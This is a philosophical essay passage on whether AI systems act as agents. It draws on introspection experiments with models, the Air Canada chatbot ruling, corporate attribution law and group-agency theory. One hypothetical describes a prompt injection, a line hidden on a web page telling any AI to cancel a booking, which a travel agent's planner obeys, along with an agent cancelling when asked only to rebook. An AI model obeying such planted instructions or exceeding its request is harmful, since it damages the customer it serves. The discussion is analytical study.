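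The patterns matter much more than this suggests. The researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. They then swapped that concept for another by changing either the reportable part of its pattern or the remainder. The new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials when they swapped the reportable part, and in 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder. They also repeated Lindsey's test for planted thoughts using the new patterns, and the model reported the planted concept in most trials. This supports his finding that some reports depend on internal states, though they didn't repeat his test with prefilled words.

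The model also uses the same patterns in other tasks. The researchers gave it prompts about France and replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China". The model could then answer with China's capital, language or continent, depending on the prompt. Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps produced the expected answer 76 times, or 101 times at double strength.

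Gurnee and colleagues compare this arrangement to the global workspace theory of consciousness, which Neil Levy uses in his account of responsibility. They don't claim that the model has everything the theory describes. In particular, the brain's workspace sends information back through repeated loops, while the model's works within a single pass through its layers. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, commented on the work at Anthropic's invitation in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They explain that the study was still changing as they wrote, partly in response to their questions.

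In one experiment, researchers gave a model a passage in Spanish and swapped the model's pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked which language the passage was in, the model answered "French", and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish. The model evidently used different information to continue the passage than to answer questions about it. A model might therefore be wrong about why it wrote something even if its reports accurately reflect what is in the workspace.

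Gurnee and colleagues also found that post-training brings the Assistant's reactions into the workspace. When someone prefilled an answer that went against the model's preferences, the pattern for "but" became active, although the model didn't output the word. So some reportable reaction to a prefill can apparently arise without a question to prompt it. The Llama model makes the comparison only when it has to give a verdict, but this may not be true of other models.

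The workspace seems to help the model write about experience, whoever the experience belongs to. When the researchers suppressed the most active patterns, the model described its own "stream of consciousness" in a flat, mechanical way, and its description of a person waiting by the phone for news they dreaded also became flatter. It would therefore be a mistake to infer from the workspace that the model has experiences.

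### Whose word is "bread"?

The experimenter wrote "bread", and the model's later answer that it meant the word doesn't change that. She arranged that answer too, which weakens any objection based on the view that later endorsement can make an action one's own. Her records would be better evidence of who wrote the word than the model's answers.

The case is harder when nobody interferes. Because the software usually picks tokens partly at random, it will occasionally pick one to which the model gave a very low probability. Suppose it picks "bread". If the model called this an accident, that would be a fair description, even though nobody else put the word there. Whether the word is the model's own depends partly on whether we count the random choice as part of the model. We could credit the word to the whole system that produced the answer and still deny that it came from anything like an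 intention.

The best evidence for attributing ordinary text to a model comes from cases in which a plan shapes the words. Gurnee and colleagues had a model complete a rhyming couplet and found the pattern for "fight", the rhyme it would use, before it wrote the line. When they replaced this pattern with the one for "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight". The plan had influenced the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme. When "bread" is prefilled, no such plan in the model produces the word.

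One of Lindsey's trials also gives a little evidence of guidance. The model began to deny that it noticed a planted thought, produced the word "amphitheaters" where it made no sense, remarked that this was odd and changed its answer. It corrected itself while answering, which is more than it does when it disowns a word after someone asks. A single example can't show how often models do this.

The workspace provides some integration, since one piece of information can serve many tasks. It also meets part of Levy's condition for responsibility, because it makes information widely available. But Levy thinks the relevant facts must be available to a person's values and commitments, and finding a workspace doesn't show that a model has any. The integration that agency requires must also serve the ends of the whole. These experiments don't show whether the model has ends of its own, or whether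 the whole is the network, the Assistant or the system a company sells.

The fact that a language model checks its words against an earlier plan does not show that it has a point of view from which some words are its own. A lift also compares the floor it has reached with the floor someone chose, and corrects itself if they differ, yet the journey is not its own in that sense. A language model's check is far more flexible than a lift's, but the experiments measure only that flexibility, not whether it makes the model a subject.

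The model's mistakes don't show that there is no subject either. People also claim movements caused by an electrode as their own and give reasons for them, and nobody concludes from this that they have no minds. Lindsey says that his results don't address whether models have subjective experience, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on it. The question would stay open even if a model never mistook a prefill for its own words, because the model could succeed by correctly comparing the text with its plans, whether or not there was a subject to whom a mistake would matter.

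## Systems with many parts: an airline's chatbot and groups of AI agents

A customer who types a question into a company's website usually reaches a service with many parts, and a language model may be only one of them. If the answer is wrong, we can ask whether the mistake belongs to the model, the service or the company. A Canadian tribunal had to answer a similar question in a dispute about the price of two flights.

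Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that someone who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the airline issuing the ticket. The reply also linked to a page on which the airline ruled out claims made after travel (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Civil Resolution Tribunal, 2024). Moffatt bought two full-price flights and applied for the reduction within a week. The airline refused, but an employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

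Air Canada argued, without saying why, that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, though the airline hadn't put it that way. He called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just a part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

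Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which depended on whether the airline had carelessly given misleading information and whether Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money. Rivers therefore didn't need to decide whether the chatbot had done anything. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, so the carelessness was the airline's own. He ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

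In an email to other lawyers titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called this a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. That is fair, since small-claims decisions like this one don't bind the courts, and the airline gave Rivers no information about how the chatbot worked. But the airline's argument would probably have failed even if a human employee had given the advice, because employers are generally responsible for what their staff tell customers.

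### How a company acts

A company can act only through people and machines, so the law needs rules about whose acts count as the company's. In *Meridian*, a 1995 case about a breach of New Zealand's securities law, Lord Hoffmann described several kinds of rule. Under a company's constitution, a vote of the board may count as the company's decision. Under the general law, a company is bound by contracts its managers sign with authority, and must pay for harm its employees carelessly cause at work. If these rules don't settle the matter, a court must decide whose act or knowledge should count as the company's under the law at issue.

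Two investment managers at Meridian bought a large stake in another company without disclosing it. Meridian's board did not know, but the court treated one manager's knowledge as the company's. Otherwise, a company could have avoided the duty to disclose by keeping its board uninformed.

An argument similar to Air Canada's did succeed in an English case in 1971. A Tesco shop had charged a customer the full price for washing powder that a poster advertised at a discount, because the shop's manager hadn't checked the shelves. The law gave a company a defence if it had taken proper precautions and the offence was the fault of "another person". The House of Lords accepted that the manager was another person for this purpose. If the manager had carelessly injured a customer instead, Tesco would have had to pay damages. Whether the law attributes an act to a company can therefore depend on the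 legal question at issue.

A company can also adopt an act it never authorised. Lawyers use "agent" for someone with power to act for another person, the principal. If an agent goes beyond that power, the principal can ratify the act, which then counts as authorised from the start. In *Bolton Partners v Lambert* (1889), a man offered to take over a company's sugar works, and a director accepted without authority. The company ratified the acceptance only after the man had withdrawn his offer. The Court of Appeal still held him to the contract, because the ratification took effect from the day the director accepted.

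Ratification gives later endorsement legal effect, with restrictions that avoid some of the problems endorsement has as a theory of what makes a person's actions her own. The principal must know the important facts, can't accept only the favourable parts of a transaction, and normally can't withdraw its approval later. The agent must also have claimed to be acting for the principal. In *Keighley, Maxsted & Co v Durant* (1901), an agent bought wheat in his own name at a higher price than a firm had authorised. The firm then agreed to the purchase, but the House of Lords held that this did not bind the firm to the seller.

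The sugar company's ratification determined who was bound by the contract, but the director had still written the acceptance. A company can also be liable for an act it didn't endorse. Air Canada never approved of the chatbot's advice, but the tribunal still made the airline pay.

### Contracts that software makes

In July 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, published with a guide as UNCITRAL (2025). Under Article 7, if two parties have agreed how to attribute an automated system's actions, their agreement applies. Otherwise, an action belongs to the person who uses the system to carry it out, even if the result was unexpected. To identify that person, a court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its operation and who benefited. The guide treats automated systems as tools with no will of their own, and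 explains that another article avoids the word "decision" so as not to imply otherwise.

Attributing an action to someone doesn't settle its consequences. Suppose an airline's system sells a ticket to Tokyo for one dollar. Article 7 attributes the sale to the airline. But under Article 8, which countries can choose not to adopt, the buyer can't rely on the sale if the airline could not reasonably have expected it and the buyer knew or should have known that the airline didn't expect it.

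The drafters considered adding a rule about what the user of a system intends or knows, but left this to judges. Singapore's Court of Appeal had faced the problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault on a trading platform, a trader's program sold cryptocurrency for about 250 times its market price. The platform cancelled the trades, arguing that the trader must have known they were a mistake. Since the program had no knowledge of its own, most of the judges looked at what the programmer had known and intended when he wrote it. They concluded that the platform had no right to cancel the trades.

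A model law binds nobody until a country enacts it. UNCITRAL (2026) lists the countries that have adopted its various texts, but the version of 1 September 2026 has no column for automated contracting, so it doesn't show whether any country has enacted that model law. The Commonwealth also has a model law, which countries would likewise have to enact. According to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, it aims to help Commonwealth members adopt the newer UN texts.

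Some related rules are already binding. A 2005 convention that recognises automated contracts was in force in 18 countries when the commission adopted the model law. An Ohio statute, reproduced on the legal website Trellis, allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing. Companies can also bind themselves by agreement. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers draft terms for this that the European Law Institute has not yet approved.

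All these rules let people trade with machines without first settling whether a machine can decide anything, so they are a poor guide to that question.

### A conclusion that most of the parts reject

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some organisations really are agents, whatever their legal status. On their account, an agent represents how things are, has motivations about how things should be, and can act on the two together. These conditions are not very demanding, and one of their examples of an agent is a small robot that finds cylinders lying on a table and sets them upright. A company or a committee qualifies if its procedures give it reasonably consistent judgments and goals and lead it to act on them.

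One could object that a committee's judgment is just a summary of its members' judgments. List and Pettit's reply relies on a problem called the discursive dilemma. Suppose an airline uses three AI models to handle claims for bereavement fares. The airline pays if the person who died was a close relative and the passenger applied in time. The models judge one claim as follows:

| | Close relative? | In time? | Pay? |
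|---|---|---|---|
| First model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second model | Yes | No | No |
| Third model | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority views are inconsistent even though each model's own views are consistent. Two of the three models classify the relative as close, two classify the claim as in time, and two would refuse to pay. If the system takes a vote on each premise and bases its decision on the results, it pays a claim that most of its parts would refuse. With a third premise, such as that the passenger hasn't already had a refund, it could even pay a claim that every part would refuse, because each model might reject a different premise.

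A cleverer voting rule doesn't solve the problem. In 2002, List and Pettit proved that no procedure can meet four conditions at once:

- it works for every combination of consistent judgments the members might make;
- its results are always complete and consistent;
- it treats all members alike;
- it settles each proposition by the members' judgments on that proposition alone, and in the same way for every proposition.

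The three models show why. The last two conditions mean that only the number of models that accept a proposition can matter. In the table, exactly two models accept each of these statements: "the relative was close", "the claim was in time" and "the airline should not pay". If two votes are enough, the system accepts all three, which contradict each other under the airline's rule. If two votes are not enough, the system rejects all three and has to hold that the relative was not close, that the claim was late and that the airline should pay, which also contradicts the rule.

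Voting on the premises gives up the last condition, but there can be good reason to do it. Suppose each model is right about each premise 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The system then pays about 80 per cent of valid claims if the models vote on the premises, and about 70 per cent if they vote on the conclusion. But voting on the premises also leads it to pay more of the claims that fail on one premise, about 9 per cent instead of 7. Three copies of the same model would tend to make the same mistakes, so these figures are too optimistic for many real systems.

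The example shows that we can't always infer a system's judgment from a vote of its parts. It is weaker evidence that the system is an agent, because an engineer at the airline chose to have the models vote on the premises, and that choice made the result consistent. In a human committee, the members themselves usually notice that their votes conflict and find a way to deal with it. A system that could notice such conflicts and revise its own procedure would be a better candidate for being an agent.

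List and Pettit also require more for responsibility than for agency. To be responsible, a group must face a choice that matters morally, be able to understand and judge its options, and have enough control to choose between them. The robot with the cylinders is an agent on their account, but nobody could blame it for breaking one.

### One wrong action by an AI agent

Many current AI agents combine several models with ordinary software. In a typical design, one language model, the planner, divides a task into steps. Helper models do smaller jobs, such as summarising an email. Tools let the system search a database or make a payment, and a filter blocks actions that break certain rules. To use a tool, the planner writes the tool's name and the details it needs. The software then runs the tool and returns the result to the planner. This repeats until the task is finished or the software stops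 it.

Suppose Marta asks a travel company's agent to move her flight to Lisbon from Friday to Saturday, and it cancels the flight instead. This could have happened in at least three ways.

1. The planner worked out that it would be cheaper to cancel and book again than to pay the fee for a change, and cancelled before checking whether there were seats on Saturday.
2. A helper summarised Marta's email as a request to cancel, and the planner followed the summary.
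3. A helper fetched a web page on which a stranger had hidden a line telling any AI to cancel the booking. Language models receive instructions and information alike as text, and the planner took the line for an instruction.

We test for guidance by asking whether the system is ready to correct the action if it goes wrong. When the planner has chosen the cheaper route, the system might compare the result with Marta's request, find that Saturday is full and try to get her Friday seat back. After the bad summary, the same check would miss the error if it used the summary instead of the email. The system would competently pursue the wrong goal, like a driver who has misread an address. It might also pursue the stranger's goal competently, trying again if its first attempt to cancel failed. Guidance therefore shows that the system was pursuing a goal, but not how it came to have that goal.

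All three histories also involve integration, if that means only that the parts worked together. The bad summary doesn't change this. A man who misreads a label and puts salt in his coffee has still salted his coffee, even though the mistake began with his eyes. If the helper could reach the booking database itself and had cancelled the flight while the planner was still comparing prices, the case would be more like an anarchic hand, because the part that acted would be acting independently of what the rest of the system was trying to do.

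The stranger's line is a harder case for this test. The parts' cooperation normally serves the company and its customers, but this time it served somebody else. John Hyman's principle concerns what the cooperation is for in general, so under that principle the cancellation would probably count as the system's own. We could say much the same of an employee who cancels a booking because a caller tricked them.

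Responsiveness to reasons is easier to test in an AI agent than in a person, because engineers can rerun the same task with one thing changed. For example, they could add a sentence to Marta's email saying that she must not lose her Friday seat. A planner that had been trying to save money might now check Saturday first. But if the helper left the new sentence out of its summary, the planner couldn't respond to it, and the system as a whole would fail to respond to a reason that its planner was capable of responding to.

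If the planner obeys the stranger no matter what Marta writes, it looks as though an outsider has taken control. If it refuses once her email clearly conflicts with the hidden line, it is more like the tricked employee, who acted for what seemed a good reason. The engineers would need many runs to tell which, because the models' outputs vary by chance.

Endorsement gives us the least evidence. If Marta asks the agent whether it meant to cancel, it may well reply that she asked it to. But a language model's reports about its own words are unreliable, and this planner might never have seen her email. The filter let the cancellation through, but that isn't approval if the filter checks only for payments over a certain amount. The company might stand by the cancellation, but that would be the company's endorsement, not the agent's.

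On these tests, the cancellation to save money is the best candidate for the system's own decision, if such a system can decide anything. The cancellation after the bad summary was the system's mistake, though a helper caused it. Whether the stranger's cancellation was the system's own depends on how the planner responds when the reasons change. Marta can complain to the company in any case, but the engineers need to know which history is true, because improving the planner won't fix a bad summary.

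### Where the control lies

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) proposes describing such systems by where control is located. Often the surrounding software, not the model, stores the memory, grants permission to use tools and determines when to try again or stop. The model receives this information only if the software includes it in the model's input. The paper calls this division a "Cartesian cut", after Descartes's separation of mind and body, but uses the term only to describe a design. In brains, by contrast, prediction, memory and the control of movement are closely connected.

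If this is right, we can't attribute everything an AI agent does to its model. The same model can do well or badly depending on small changes in how the software presents a task. If Marta's agent cancels her hotel as well because the software failed to stop it, there may be nothing in the planner that explains why the agent kept going.

The cut also creates a problem for applying Executive Integration to these systems. In a typical AI agent, the software does part of the executive system's work when it stores notes, blocks tools and passes tasks to a helper. The executive system would then be partly a model and partly fixed rules, and would belong to the whole agent rather than to the model.

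It may not matter that some control lies outside the model, since a man with a poor memory who runs his life from a diary still makes his own plans. But he writes the diary himself, whereas the travel company can change the agent's stopping rule without involving the model. The division between the model and its software may also be weakening, because developers increasingly train models on the results of using tools, so a model can learn for itself when to stop or try something else. The paper predicts that this will make agents more independent of their software and harder to oversee from outside.

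### Agents made of agents

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit has called for a theory of agents made up of other agents. Game theory describes how agents on the same level deal with one another, such as two firms competing for customers. Kulveit thinks we have no equally good account of how a firm relates to its employees, or a state to its citizens. With such a theory, we might be able to say when a larger agent serves its members, when it exploits them, and when one member has taken over the whole.

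A natural reply is that an agent's parts are rarely agents themselves. A spinal circuit has no goals, and neither does the filter in Marta's travel agent. When Hyman calls a person's agency the collective agency of the cells, he means only that cells bring about changes, not that they bargain with one another. Companies and states are unusual because their parts are people. On this view, a general theory of how parts make up an agent should be mainly about mechanisms.

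This seems right about most of Marta's travel agent, but less so about a group of planners that each have tools and a task. If 700 of 1,200 such planners join in something that nobody authorised, it is unclear whether the system decided to do it. A majority isn't enough to make a group decision. If 700 of 1,200 spectators leave a match early because it is raining, the crowd hasn't decided to go home. List and Pettit would look for a procedure that turns many judgments into one and keeps it consistent with the group's other judgments. Without such a procedure, agents may influence one another a great deal and still not form a larger agent.

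Some people would say that agency is a status we give to people and organisations, not a property of any one system, so there is nothing here to discover. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart defended a view like this in 1949. He thought that when we say "he did it", we are mainly ascribing responsibility, as a judge does, rather than describing what happened. In *Meridian*, Hoffmann similarly denied that there was any company "as such" apart from the rules of attribution.

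This fits the law well. The Tesco manager's oversight could be his own for one purpose and the company's for another, which would be strange if we were trying to discover a hidden fact about Tesco. But Peter Geach objected to Hart that we can say "if he did it, he'll have left fingerprints" without ascribing responsibility to anyone, and Hart later gave up the view. We could agree to hold the travel company liable for every cancellation, but no agreement could settle whether the helper misread Marta's email.

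Accountability may depend on social practices more than action does. Fleig-Goldstein makes commitment a condition of accountability. This could mean that we can hold something to account only if it can commit itself to doing something and we can later hold it to that. Suppose the agent apologises to Marta and promises to find her another flight. If nothing from the conversation is stored, the same model may have no record of the promise when she returns the next day, and no reason to keep it.

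The developers could give the agent a permanent memory and instruct it to keep its promises. Marta could then rely on it more, as she might on a good reminder service. It isn't clear that this would be enough for commitment, which also seems to require that the agent treat a broken promise as something it has to put right. The company can already do this in the limited sense that it keeps records, has money and can be taken to court, whereas Air Canada's chatbot could not have paid Moffatt the $812.02 itself.
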